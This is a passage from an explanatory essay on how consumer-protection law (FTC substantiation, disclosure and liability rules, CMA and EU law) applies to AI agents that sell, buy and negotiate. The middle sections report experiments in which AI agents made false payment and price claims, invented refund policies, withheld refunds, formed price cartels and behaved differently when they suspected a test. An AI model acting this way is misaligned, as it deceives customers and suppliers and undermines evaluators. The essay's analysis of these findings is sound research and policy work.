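# Disclosure, substantiation and liability rules against deception by competing AI agents

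## How the law polices commercial claims, and why AI agents strain it

A commercial AI agent is an AI system that sells, buys, negotiates or serves customers on behalf of a business or a person. Laws against deceptive selling were written long before such systems existed, with human sellers and buyers in mind. They use three kinds of rules. Substantiation rules require a seller to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Disclosure rules require a seller to give buyers certain information. Liability rules require a named party to pay for or remedy the harm a false claim causes. AI agents strain all three because they can make more claims, and make them faster, than people can check.

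Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, describes several such agents in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A selling agent might run a marketing campaign, including its price claims, special offers and paid endorsements. A customer-service agent might decide refund requests under a shop's returns policy. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), by the law professor Christoph Busch, describes buying agents that can book a flight or switch a household to another electricity supplier. The deployer is the business or person that uses an agent and profits from it. The developer is the company that builds the underlying model or software, and it is often a different firm.

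In March 2026 most of these agents still worked within narrow limits. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) found that businesses used them mainly in customer service, sales and internal operations, often with a human taking over hard cases. Busch cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030.

Selling agents compete when their deployers seek the same buyers. Suppose one agent falsely says a heater will halve a household's bills, while another accurately describes an equally good heater. The accurate agent loses the sale to its rival. A deployer who adjusts its agent according to sales will then push it towards exaggeration, perhaps without ever asking for it. Beales, Craswell and Salop (1980), economists and lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned in *Information Remedies for Consumer Protection* that a firm may profit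 from buyers' false beliefs while its competitors have too little incentive to correct them.

### What counts as deception

The FTC enforces the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) drew from its past cases a test with three parts:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
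2. The consumer in question is one acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller aims at a particular group, the FTC takes the view of a reasonable member of that group.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

Federal judges use the same test; the Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court, stated it in a case about phone-card vending machines.

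"Likely to mislead" means that the FTC need not show that a claim actually deceived anyone. The reasonableness requirement protects sellers from eccentric readings, such as the belief, in the FTC's own example, that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can still be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable people. The FTC presumes that any express claim is material, on the theory that a business would not make a claim its customers did not care about. Obvious puffery falls outside the test, but this exception is narrow. When one company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC declined to treat the phrase as puffery.

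None of the three parts requires intent to deceive. The Tenth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Freecom Communications, Inc.* (2005) explains why. A group of companies had sold small sweet-vending machines as a home business, telling buyers to expect about $80 a month from each. An independent operator put the figure at $18 in testimony, and the companies' own market surveyor put the average in the low thirties. The appeal was about legal fees, so the judges had to decide only whether the FTC's case had a basis, and they held that it did. The court reasoned that the law exists mainly to protect the public and only secondarily to punish wrongdoers, so the FTC need not prove intent to deceive. The FTC also need not prove that buyers relied on the claim or were harmed by it, because then it could never act before consumers were harmed.

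This test is convenient when the speaker is a machine, because nobody has to settle whether a language model can intend anything or whether it believed what it wrote. The test treats a chatbot that invents a warranty through a statistical error the same as a salesman who invents one to earn a commission, because both mislead the buyer.

Knowledge does matter for remedies. To stop an individual executive from continuing a company's deception, the FTC must show that the executive took part or had authority to control it. To make the executive pay consumers, it must also show that buyers relied on the claim and that the executive knew, or should have known, that it was false. Proof of knowledge also helps with the basic test, because the FTC presumes a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known it was false. With human sales staff, that proof might be an incriminating memo, but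 an agent may make the same false claim without one, leaving investigators to argue about what the deployer should have known.

### Substantiation, disclosure and liability

The three families differ in what they demand, of whom, and when.

| Family | What it demands | Of whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiation | Evidence for a factual claim | The seller who makes the claim | Before the claim |
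| Disclosure | Set information, such as who is speaking, who paid, or how good the product is | The seller or its agent | Before or while the buyer chooses |
| Liability | Payment or repair for harm from a false claim | A party that the law names, such as the deployer or developer | After the harm |

Each kind of rule can fail in its own way, and Beales and colleagues had identified several of these failures by 1980. Substantiation rules cover only objective claims. Because evidence costs money, a firm may switch to vague, unverifiable language if that sells equally well, and buyers then lose the true factual claims along with the false ones. A selling agent that tries thousands of phrasings would probably find such language quickly.

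Disclosure takes up space and attention. A thirty-second slot on American prime-time television cost $54,000 on average in early 1979, so a disclosure of four or five seconds took up $7,200 to $9,000 worth of airtime. If only certain claims trigger the duty to disclose, sellers may drop those claims, including useful ones. And a disclosure that nobody understands is useless. AI may help here. Busch points out that a buying agent does not tire of reading, so a rule could require far more detail than a person would tolerate, in a form that software can filter.

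Liability can remove the need for information. If the law requires the maker of a washing machine to repair it free for five years, the buyer hardly needs to know how often it breaks down. But liability only works if somebody notices the harm and traces it to a party that can pay.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, compare penalties for a dangerous act with penalties for the harm it causes. An inspector can fine a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, or wait for the tank to burst. A substantiation rule penalizes the act, since a seller without evidence is in breach even if the claim is true. Penalties for the act can be smaller and deter equally well, because most substandard tanks never burst. This is useful when the offender could not afford to pay for a disaster.

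### What buyers can check, and when

Which family of rules can work depends on the product quality at issue. Buyers can check some qualities before they pay, such as a coat's price or colour. They can check others only through use, such as whether the coat keeps out rain or lasts three winters. They cannot check a third kind, which economists call credence attributes, even after buying. "Organic" is one, since an organic carrot and an ordinary one may look and taste the same. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) uses the example of having an appendix removed. The patient recovers either way and cannot tell whether the organ was diseased.

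The law has least to do where buyers can check claims for themselves. The FTC says it will look closely before suing over goods that are inexpensive, frequently bought and easy to judge, because a seller who wants repeat custom has little reason to misdescribe them. Liability works well for qualities that show in use, since a disappointed customer knows that something is wrong and has a motive to complain. But buyers cannot detect a false credence claim, such as "organic" on a carrot, even after eating it, so a system that relies on complaints will not catch it. Someone has to examine the evidence instead, which requires either substantiation or disclosure by a body that has inspected the farm.

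Competition makes this worse. Beales and colleagues observed that sellers put their effort into whatever buyers can see. If buyers take a shiny exterior as a sign of a sound engine, used-car dealers will over-invest in polishing their cars until buyers can no longer judge the engine by the exterior. The easiest equivalent for a selling agent is well-written sales copy.

Buying agents could shift some of these boundaries. Busch expects them to consult more reviews, forums and product tests than any shopper could. That would let a buyer learn before paying what once took a winter to find out. It would not help with the carrot unless someone had tested it and published the result.

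### When deception pays

A penalty deters only if it outweighs what the deception earns. Let g be the seller's gain from each false claim, N the number of such claims per day, and L the detection lag: the number of days between a false claim and the moment when someone able to act finds out. Over that time the seller gains g × N × L. If p is the chance of being caught and F the penalty, the seller should expect to pay p × F. Deception therefore stops being profitable when

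**F ≥ (g × N × L) / p**

A hypothetical agent makes 10,000 false claims a day, each worth $2 to its deployer, and the authorities take 300 days to find out. The deployer gains $2 × 10,000 × 300 = $6 million. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty must reach $120 million to deter this. If the lag falls to one day, $400,000 is enough. If the lag stays at 300 days but detection is certain, the penalty must still be $6 million. In this example, detecting deception sooner reduces the necessary penalty much more than catching a larger share of offenders does.

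The condition above is related to a formula that Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, in which the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. The condition uses the seller's gain instead, so it gives the minimum fine that makes deception unprofitable. Where buyers lose more than the seller gains, as with a false safety claim, the harm-based fine would be higher. Both versions assume that the offender cares only about average outcomes. The condition above also leaves out loss of reputation, which might matter more than the fine for a well-known brand.

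Enforcement errors raise the penalty needed to deter deception. Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence weakens when enforcers let guilty parties off, and also when they punish innocent ones, because honesty then no longer guarantees avoiding punishment. If each type of error occurs in 10% of the cases enforcers pursue, p effectively falls by a fifth, and the $120 million in the example becomes $150 million. An automated checker that detects deception quickly but often accuses honest sellers therefore loses some of the deterrence it adds.

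Penalties and redress are also limited by what defendants can pay. In the vending-machine case, sales had peaked at nearly $100 million a year, yet the ten defendants who settled filed financial statements showing that they could not pay redress. Statutes also cap fines. According to the CMA, British fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, so only a company with sales of at least $1.2 billion could be fined $120 million. For a smaller deployer in the invented example, deception would still be profitable on average, unless orders to compensate customers made up the difference.

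The deployer does this arithmetic. An agent does not respond to fines unless someone has built it to take them into account, so a penalty changes an agent's claims only by giving a person or company a reason to reconfigure it. The CMA accordingly treats a business as responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even when another firm designed or supplied the agent.

### Four pressures

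The most obvious strain that agents add is volume, which is N in the condition. The CMA advises businesses to have an experienced person review an agent's exchanges regularly. If an agent holds 10,000 conversations a day and each takes a minute to read, reading them all would occupy about 21 people full time, so in practice reviewers will read a sample. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a party who is liable only when careless will, after taking due care, ignore the harm that remains and do too much of the activity. A deployer that had tested its agent properly would then have no reason to consider the false claims that still got through, however many conversations it added. Strict liability would give it a reason, because it would be liable for any harm those claims caused, even if it had been careful.

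Enforcement can lag years behind a deceptive claim, and AI agents make that lag a bigger problem because they can introduce a claim, change it and drop it within an afternoon. The FTC sued the vending-machine companies in 1996 over conduct that it dated from January 1993, and the last defendant's trial began in October 2001.

Claims tailored to a single listener are harder for others to see. Rivals, journalists and officials can all read a billboard, but a private chat is seen by one customer, who may not know that the next customer was told something different. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that finer personalisation could make steering less visible to the people being steered. Tailored claims are also harder to prove. Even in the vending-machine trial, where the sales pitch was given to many people, the judge excluded three of four customers as witnesses because they could not confirm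 having heard the exact statements in the FTC's complaint. The three-part test also fits awkwardly, since it is unclear what a "reasonable member of that group" would be when the group is one person. However, software can record every word it produces, unlike a door-to-door salesman. If deployers have to keep those records and let inspectors read them, the chance of being caught could rise.

Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes a human decision-maker throughout, an assumption that fails when the buyer is an AI agent. For example, a shopper must explicitly acknowledge a duty to pay, typically by pressing a button, but an agent that deals directly with a shop's software never encounters the button. Agents are presumably immune to emotional advertising and may also resist countdown timers better than people do, although Busch calls this benefit plausible but unproven. However, tiny changes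 to a product photograph, invisible to people, can alter what an agent takes the product to be, and instructions hidden in a web page can hijack its behaviour. Because no human reads those instructions, it is hard to judge whether they would mislead a reasonable consumer. Busch counts the lack of any EU provision protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in the law. He also finds little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the trader should bear the loss when a manipulated agent buys the wrong thing.

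## Two experiments in which AI systems compete for customers

Two experiments show what AI agents do when they compete for buyers and nobody punishes false statements. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run rival vending-machine businesses and email one another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, researchers trained language models on the responses of simulated customers.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, built the Arena to simulate a single location in San Francisco. Usually four agents compete there, each running a vending machine for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes out of business after missing the fee ten days in a row. The agents buy stock from suppliers, set their own prices and watch what their rivals charge. They can also send each other money, goods and private emails. They all sell to the same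 customers, and Andon Labs scores each agent on its own profit.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 of these runs. The agents used 13 models and had instructions to run their businesses profitably. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Other Arena runs put more pressure on the agents. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of what Anthropic published about its Mythos Preview model, describes a prompt that threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents.

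Li and colleagues call an email misaligned if it contains a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to collude by coordinating retail prices or dividing up customers. By that definition, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every run contained some. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, and about 21% involved collusion. Rates of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models and were unrelated to how much money a model made when playing alone.

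The classification had three stages. In the first, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read each email, with the names of the models hidden, and sorted it by type. In the second, the same model listed every checkable claim about the sender's identity, prices, cash, stock or past actions, and ordinary code compared each claim with the simulator's log. If the log contradicted a claim, the code marked the email as false, even if the first stage had classified it differently. In the third, the language model read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before the email, without seeing the email itself, and looked for a plan to mislead.

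One of the researchers, who had also written the labelling rules, labelled 50 emails by hand and agreed with the first stage on 46 of them. Most emails are innocent, so agreement can be high even if the first stage misses many misaligned ones. The published error rates imply that it caught only four of the seven emails that the researcher considered misaligned. A stronger check repeated all three stages with models from Google and OpenAI as judges, which gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. All three judges flagged 7.4% of the emails, and at least one flagged 16.6%. The true rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, but false factual claims were the largest category with every judge.

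### False claims from agents that had read the ledger

The agents had tools for checking facts before stating them. One tool returned the bank balance and recent transactions, and others showed current stock. Li and colleagues found 755 emails with at least one claim that these tools could check. The agent had checked at least one such claim immediately before sending the email in only 20.5% of these cases, and all such claims in 15.5%.

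The agents' false claims about past payments do not fit the explanation that they had failed to check the ledger. They made 137 such claims, and the ledger could have settled every one. In every case the agent had already read the ledger at some point, and in 73% of cases it had done so within the preceding simulated day.

There is also no sign that checking a claim just before making it made it more reliable. Claims that an agent had just checked were false 44.1% of the time, against 29.1% for other claims. The gap might be due to chance after accounting for the type of claim and the model, and agents may check more often when a situation is complicated.

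Another 70 false claims concerned goods that had supposedly been handed over. No tool recorded past handovers. Before about half of these claims, the agent checked its current stock, which could not show whether the goods had been handed over.

This complicates substantiation rules, because a deployer could give its agent complete and accurate records and the agent could still contradict them repeatedly. Telling the agent to consult the records first might not help either, though Li and colleagues did not test this. A more promising design would have separate software compare each claim with the records before the agent sends it.

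The second stage of the classification is roughly such a device, although it ran after the fact. In an audit of 46 claims, it got 40 right. Most of the difficulty lay in noticing that an email contained a checkable claim. In 72% of the cases where two judges disagreed about a flagged email, one of them had missed such a claim. The comparison code gave conflicting verdicts in only 2 of 472 disagreements. However, the simulator logs every payment and price, and few real companies could produce such complete records.

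### Intent, retaliation and scarcity

There is little evidence that the agents meant to deceive. Li and colleagues could read the reasoning behind 131 of the emails with false factual claims, and their main judge found no plan to mislead in any of them. The replacement judges found such plans in 4 of 127 emails and 5 of 105. The reasoning confirmed intent more often in the other misaligned emails, in 33 of 87 cases, mostly collusion. The main judge also found 69 emails that had passed the first two stages although their reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. All these counts are minimums, because a summary of the reasoning may leave out the incriminating part.

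So for most of the false payment claims, this evidence cannot establish that they were lies. They could still count as deception under the FTC's test, which does not require intent.

Agents were also more likely to send a rival a misaligned email if at least one of the last five emails from that rival had been misaligned. The odds ratio was 1.65, which would raise a 12.6% chance of misalignment to about 19%. The result held in every check that Li and colleagues tried, including comparisons of each agent with its own usual behaviour, but they did not run an experiment to test whether the link was causal. If it is, one persistently deceptive agent could make its rivals behave worse, and removing it would prevent more misaligned emails than just its own.

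The evidence for an effect of scarcity is much weaker. Agents that were low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email. With the replacement judges, the odds ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, neither clearly different from no effect. For false factual claims alone, it was 1.07. Low stock may make an agent more manipulative, but it doesn't help a regulator predict where false claims will appear.

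### What the agents told customers and suppliers

Consumer law mainly protects customers, whom emails between rivals leave out. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs in the same environment, looked at customers too. They ran 20 models alone and, in some experiments, in groups of four. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal product variation or by citing company policies that did not exist. Three agents formed a price cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices.

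The agents in this study paid for the computing they used, so thinking cost them money. According to their reasoning logs, they at first weighed refund requests carefully but later dismissed most of them, often without reading them properly. The same pressure would apply to checking facts, because an agent that is scored on profit and must pay each time it checks the ledger has a reason to skip the check.

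Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate, referring to refunds and price-fixing. The 131 emails without a visible plan to mislead contained false factual claims instead, so Soltes's description conflicts less with the thin evidence on intent than it seems to. But Li and colleagues point out that the Harvard work describes examples and does not measure how common they were.

Newer models have deceived suppliers as well. In September 2026, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 against each other in four Arena games and ran each model alone six times. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three colluded and all three lied to suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price its own supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the false price.

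The laboratory counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The first condition is rather easy to meet as a test of knowledge. Many of the false payment claims in the earlier runs would probably have met it because the agents had recently read the ledger, yet their reasoning showed no plan to mislead. Another solo run provides a better example of a lie. Opus 5.5 calculated a set of prices at about 79% of what it had paid and presented them as its old distributor's charges.

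Lying was not necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, made $15,515 on average in its solo runs, more than any of the three newer models. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much a lie earns. A lie can earn something, though, since the supplier matched the invented price. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the solo version, lists adversarial suppliers among the difficulties that agents face, so the suppliers are not innocent parties either.

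### Misconduct without a visible penalty

Arena agents face no court or regulator. In one set of runs they could write to a management address, but every message received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. In six of these games Claude Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing and carried no clear penalty. Without enforcement, the penalty F in the condition for when deception stops being profitable is zero, so any gain is enough to make misconduct profitable.

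The gain was small. GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 and still won, so the two models differed by about $108 a game.

Other runs suggest that some models do take penalties into account when they expect them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that still fixed prices but no longer made the false claims about refunds that earlier Claude models had made. When it turned down unethical options, it seemed to do so to avoid consequences rather than for ethical reasons. It skipped one price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". In another case, it considered whether someone might report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid it, and went ahead. If this is typical, a visible penalty could change an agent's statements both directly and by leading its deployer to reconfigure it.

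Agents may learn to prefer misconduct that is hard to catch. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it started price cartels. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) speculates that the model's refusals depend on how detectable an act is rather than how much harm it does. The laboratory warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Training may instead have taught the model to refuse insurance fraud specifically, because it is a well-known crime.

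The speculation still deserves attention because it matches what Beales and colleagues expected of human sellers, who may switch to unverifiable language when they have to prove factual claims. Stricter checks on one kind of claim could lead agents to make other kinds that nobody checks.

These results all come from simulations, and the models often recognize this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. A later version, Fable 5.2, remembered details of how the simulator worked from a published paper. It suspected that complaints and supplier failures were test questions, ordered cautiously, and finished twelfth in the solo version, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Agents may behave worse than they would in a real shop if they believe nobody is getting hurt, or better if they believe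 they are being tested. Andon Labs has since set AI systems to run real businesses in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Early entrants such as Santa Picked Up had made four sales or fewer and were losing money, which is too little trade to show whether agents behave differently in real businesses.

### Training a model on what sells

Nobody retrained the Arena agents based on how much they sold, though a real deployer probably would. Li and colleagues cite an experiment that adds this step, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by Batu El and James Zou. Small language models wrote competing sales messages, and simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then used those choices to train the models to write more like the winning messages. In one of their two training methods, the models also learned from the customers' written thoughts.

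Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The same method increased both vote share and disinformation in simulated elections, and both engagement and disinformation on simulated social media.

The training signal in this set-up came only from the customers' responses, and nobody asked for deception or rewarded it as such. A message might win because it was clearly written or because it promised a feature that the product lacked, and training would reinforce it either way. Instructions to stay truthful did not prevent this, so a deployer could not defend itself very convincingly by pointing out that it had told its agent to be honest.

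The size of the effect is harder to judge because the importance of a 14.0% rise depends on the starting level. If 5% of messages were deceptive before training, only 5.7% would be afterwards. The experiment also does not establish that the deceptive messages brought in the extra sales, since training may have improved the writing and made the messages less accurate at the same time.

The models were small, and the larger ones that companies deploy may follow instructions more reliably. The Arena results give little reason to expect this, because the more successful models there were no more honest on average than the weaker ones. Automated graders decided which messages were deceptive, and the 50 hand-labelled emails showed that such graders make mistakes. If they made the same mistakes before and after training, the direction of the result would still hold.

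The most serious limitation is that the simulated customers chose between messages but never received a product, so they could not return it, complain or warn anyone else. The experiment therefore comes closest to a market in credence attributes, where buyers never find out whether the claims were true. If a coat sold as waterproof let in the rain, bad reviews would presumably discourage some of the exaggeration.

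### Which falsehoods the rules must fit

The two experiments produced four main kinds of falsehood, and they differ in who hears them and in what record could expose them.

| Falsehood | Who hears it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment or delivery that never happened | A rival business | The agent's ledger for payments; in the Arena, nothing for deliveries |
| An invented quote or price history | A supplier | The agent's own purchase records |
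| An invented policy for refusing a refund | A customer | The deployer's written policy |
| A product claim that goes beyond the facts | A customer | The product's specification or test results |

The deployer usually holds, or could hold, the records needed to check its agent's claims. The listener is less able to check them, since a supplier cannot see what its competitor charged and a customer may not know where to find the real refund policy. This favours having the deployer check messages before its agent sends them. Collusion needs separate treatment because a proposal that everyone charge $2.50 for a soda can be made without any false statements. Rules about proof would not cover such a proposal, but competition law already forbids it.

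Li and colleagues note that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers conduct towards consumers, so it could apply to the invented refund policies and exaggerated product claims in the table, but not to the false statements between businesses.

A product claim can stay the same for months, so someone can examine the evidence once and approve the wording. A statement that an agent paid an invoice last Tuesday, or that another supplier has offered a lower price, comes up mid-conversation and concerns facts that may be a day old. If such a statement is false, only a check at the moment of sending could stop it.

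## The American rule that advertisers must hold proof before making a claim

The FTC's substantiation rule requires an advertiser to hold proof of a factual claim before publishing it. The FTC developed the rule in the early 1970s for television and magazine advertising, where a company might run a few ads a year and could check each one.

### How the rule works

In the summer of 1971 the FTC began demanding evidence from major advertisers. It set out the legal basis for this in July 1972, in a case against the drug company Pfizer, which had claimed in advertisements that its sunburn remedy, Un-Burn, numbed the nerves in burned skin. A shopper cannot test such a claim before buying, but the manufacturer can. According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, the FTC decided that a consumer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" to find out whether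 a product works. Hobbs, a lawyer who helped draft the decision, recalls that it relied on the ban on unfair practices and weighed the costs of proof against the benefits.

In a later policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained why an unproven claim is also deceptive:

1. An advertiser makes an objective claim about a product, either expressly or by implication.
2. The claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for making it.
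3. That implied message is material, because buyers would rely less on the claim if they knew the advertiser had no such basis.
4. If the advertiser has no reasonable basis, the implied message is false and the advertisement is deceptive.

Truth is therefore no defence. If a seller guesses that its heater uses 12% less electricity than older models, and the guess is right, it has still misled buyers into thinking it had grounds for the figure. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, quotes the FTC as saying that an unproven claim is unlawful "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true".

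The rule makes enforcement easier because the FTC does not need to run its own tests to show that a claim is false. It can ask the advertiser for its evidence and judge whether that evidence was good enough when the claim appeared. Higgins and McChesney say in *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough* (2003) that proof has therefore become the main focus of the FTC's work on advertising.

The FTC may consider evidence gathered after the claim only when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the original evidence was adequate, or how broad an order should be. An advertiser that tests its product only after receiving a letter from the FTC has still broken the law, but if the test shows that the claim was true, the FTC will often decide not to sue.

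### How much proof is enough

If an advertisement says "tests prove" or "doctors recommend", the advertiser must have at least the support it describes. If it mentions no particular support, the FTC asks for a "reasonable basis" and weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the proof
- the amount of proof that experts in the field consider reasonable

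The required proof therefore varies with the claim. A claim that a heater cannot start a fire needs much stronger evidence than a claim that it weighs four kilograms, because a mistake about fire could kill someone. The cost factor lets advertisers share useful information that would be too expensive to prove beyond doubt.

Health claims face a stricter standard. The FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health and safety claims, and for many claims about how well a product works, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011). This means tests or studies that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Some FTC orders specify two clinical trials.

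Advertisers also need proof for what they imply. The 1984 statement says that firms should generally be aware of the reasonable interpretations of their advertisements and must hold evidence for them. In the Wonder Bread case, a television advertisement showed a scientist looking into a child's ear at sluggish actors dressed as brain cells. After the child ate a slice of bread, the cells danced and called for homework. The baker, Interstate Bakeries, had evidence for the claims it thought it was making about calcium. But the FTC understood the advertisement to mean the bread would make children think better immediately, and the company had no proof of that. Interstate settled without admitting wrongdoing.

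Higgins and McChesney argue that the case was unnecessary because the message had not led anyone to buy more bread. They had worked as consultants for the baker, so their judgement deserves some caution. Still, the dispute shows that a company can hold sound evidence that does not support what its audience takes an advertisement to mean.

### What FTC action costs advertisers

Before 1975 the FTC could usually only order a first offender to stop, and many observers doubted that this deterred anyone. In 1981 the economist Sam Peltzman tested that view by examining share prices around 23 advertising cases from 1960 to 1975. Companies lost 1% to 2% of their value in the month before a complaint and about another 2% in the month after. According to a summary of an earlier draft, hosted by the Cato Institute, advertisers generally spent less on the affected brands after a complaint. The effects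 on buyers were weaker. Sales of some products slowed, but often only temporarily or too gradually to link clearly to the case.

A larger study by two FTC economists, Mathios and Plummer (1988), in *Regulation of Advertising*, covered 136 FTC cases against companies listed on the New York and American stock exchanges. They compared how each company's shares moved around each announcement with an estimate of how they would normally have moved with the market. Companies that fought the FTC lost 1.2% of their value over the three days around the complaint, 1.8% around an unfavourable ruling by the FTC's own judge, and 1.9% around the final order that followed. A company that was ruled against at every stage would have lost nearly 5% of its value in all, usually without paying any fine.

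Companies that settled immediately showed no loss in share value if the settlement was the first public news of the case. This was the most common outcome, with 62 cases or groups of related cases. Investors may have heard about these cases beforehand and already lowered the share price, or the cases may have mattered less. Higgins and McChesney found the same pattern for Wonder Bread's owner and attributed it partly to the company having dropped the advertisement long before.

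The FTC dismissed its cases against four companies. Their shares had fallen about 2% when the complaints became known, and they did not recover when the cases were dismissed. Four cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, an accusation can hurt honest advertisers almost as much as dishonest ones. Mathios and Plummer warn that this could deter useful advertising.

Share prices measure what investors expect an advertiser to lose, not whether the challenged claims were false or whether buyers benefited. Neither study separates cases about missing proof from cases about false statements, and both cover only listed companies. Many deployers of sales agents will be small private firms, which may have little reputation to protect.

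### Whether the rule makes advertising more believable

The rule's effect on advertising as a whole is harder to measure. Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, compared indirect signs from before and after the FTC introduced the rule: how heavily firms advertised, which media they used, how the wealth of media companies changed, and how well new entrants did. New entrants' success is informative because buyers have little reason to trust an unknown brand's advertising unless something else makes it credible. Sauer and Leffler concluded that the rule probably did make advertising more credible.

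However, they did not test whether the claims themselves were more accurate. The advertising industry also set up its own tribunal in 1971, just as the FTC began demanding proof, so the tribunal may be partly responsible if advertising became more credible in the following years.

Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, examined how sales changed when the FTC stopped particular health claims. From 135 FTC health cases, they selected four well-known products sold in ordinary shops: Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal, the yogurt Activia, the yogurt drink DanActive, and Airborne, a supplement sold as a defence against colds. The claims were about credence attributes, which buyers cannot verify even after using a product. A parent could not tell, for example, whether the cereal had improved a child's attention by nearly 20%, as Kellogg's advertised. Rao and Wang followed the purchases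 of tens of thousands of American households before and after the FTC announced each settlement.

Four months after the announcements, monthly revenue had fallen by 12% (Activia) to 67% (Airborne). The drop remained after Rao and Wang accounted for prices, advertising and competing products. There was no significant drop for similar products that shoppers were unlikely to buy instead, such as hot oatmeal in place of the cereal. Cereal revenue fell most steeply among households that had not bought the cereal before the claim appeared. That makes sense if the claim had attracted new buyers while existing customers bought the cereal because they liked it.

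Rao and Wang could not separate the effect of ending the claims from the effect of news reports that they were false. The television advertisements with the original attention claim had stopped before the cereal's settlement, although boxes carrying it were probably still on the shelves. The publicity may therefore have caused much of the measured effect. The study also provides little evidence about less famous products, because it excluded 54 cases involving internet scams or goods sold only online. Those cases are probably closer to what many sales agents will sell.

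Stopping a claim may not be enough to deter the next one. Rao and Wang estimate that Kellogg's attention claim brought in $105 million in extra revenue over 32 months, if it caused the whole rise in the cereal's market share. A later class action settlement set aside $4 million for customers. Even if only 10% of that revenue had been profit, Kellogg's would have gained $10.5 million, more than twice the settlement.

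### Slow orders and little money

Most of these claims ran for a long time before the FTC acted publicly. The dates below come from Rao and Wang, from Higgins and McChesney, and, for the last case, from the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

| Product | Claim first made | Settlement made public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activia yogurt | February 2006 | December 2010 | 4 years 10 months |
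| DanActive yogurt drink | January 2007 | December 2010 | 3 years 11 months |
| Frosted Mini-Wheats | January 2008 | April 2009 | 1 year 3 months |
| Wonder Bread | Second half of 2000 | March 2002 | About 1½ years |
| "Active Listening" advertising service | 2023 | May 2026 | About 3 years |

The FTC detected the claim sooner than this in each case, because it investigates privately before it announces anything. But a seller can keep earning from a claim until it has to stop making it. An agent that writes 10,000 sales messages a day would write about 4.6 million in the time the fastest of these cases took. Companies that fight a case can make it last much longer. The FTC's cases against three painkiller makers began in 1973 and did not end until 1985.

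The FTC has trouble recovering money. For decades, when it sued in federal court to stop a deceptive practice, it also asked the court to order refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law behind those lawsuits lets courts stop a practice but not order refunds.

The FTC can still seek refunds or penalties when a company breaks a specific FTC rule, such as the one on selling business opportunities, and penalties when it violates an earlier order. The FTC can also sue for refunds after winning a case in its own tribunal, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

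That last requirement may be hard to meet when an AI agent makes the claim. The FTC can order a company to stop without proving intent, but it may struggle to show the dishonesty it needs for a refund if nobody at the company told the agent to exaggerate or noticed that it had. The penalty F for a first offence, in the condition for when deception stops being profitable, could then be close to zero, apart from legal costs and lost reputation.

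### Faster routes for competitors
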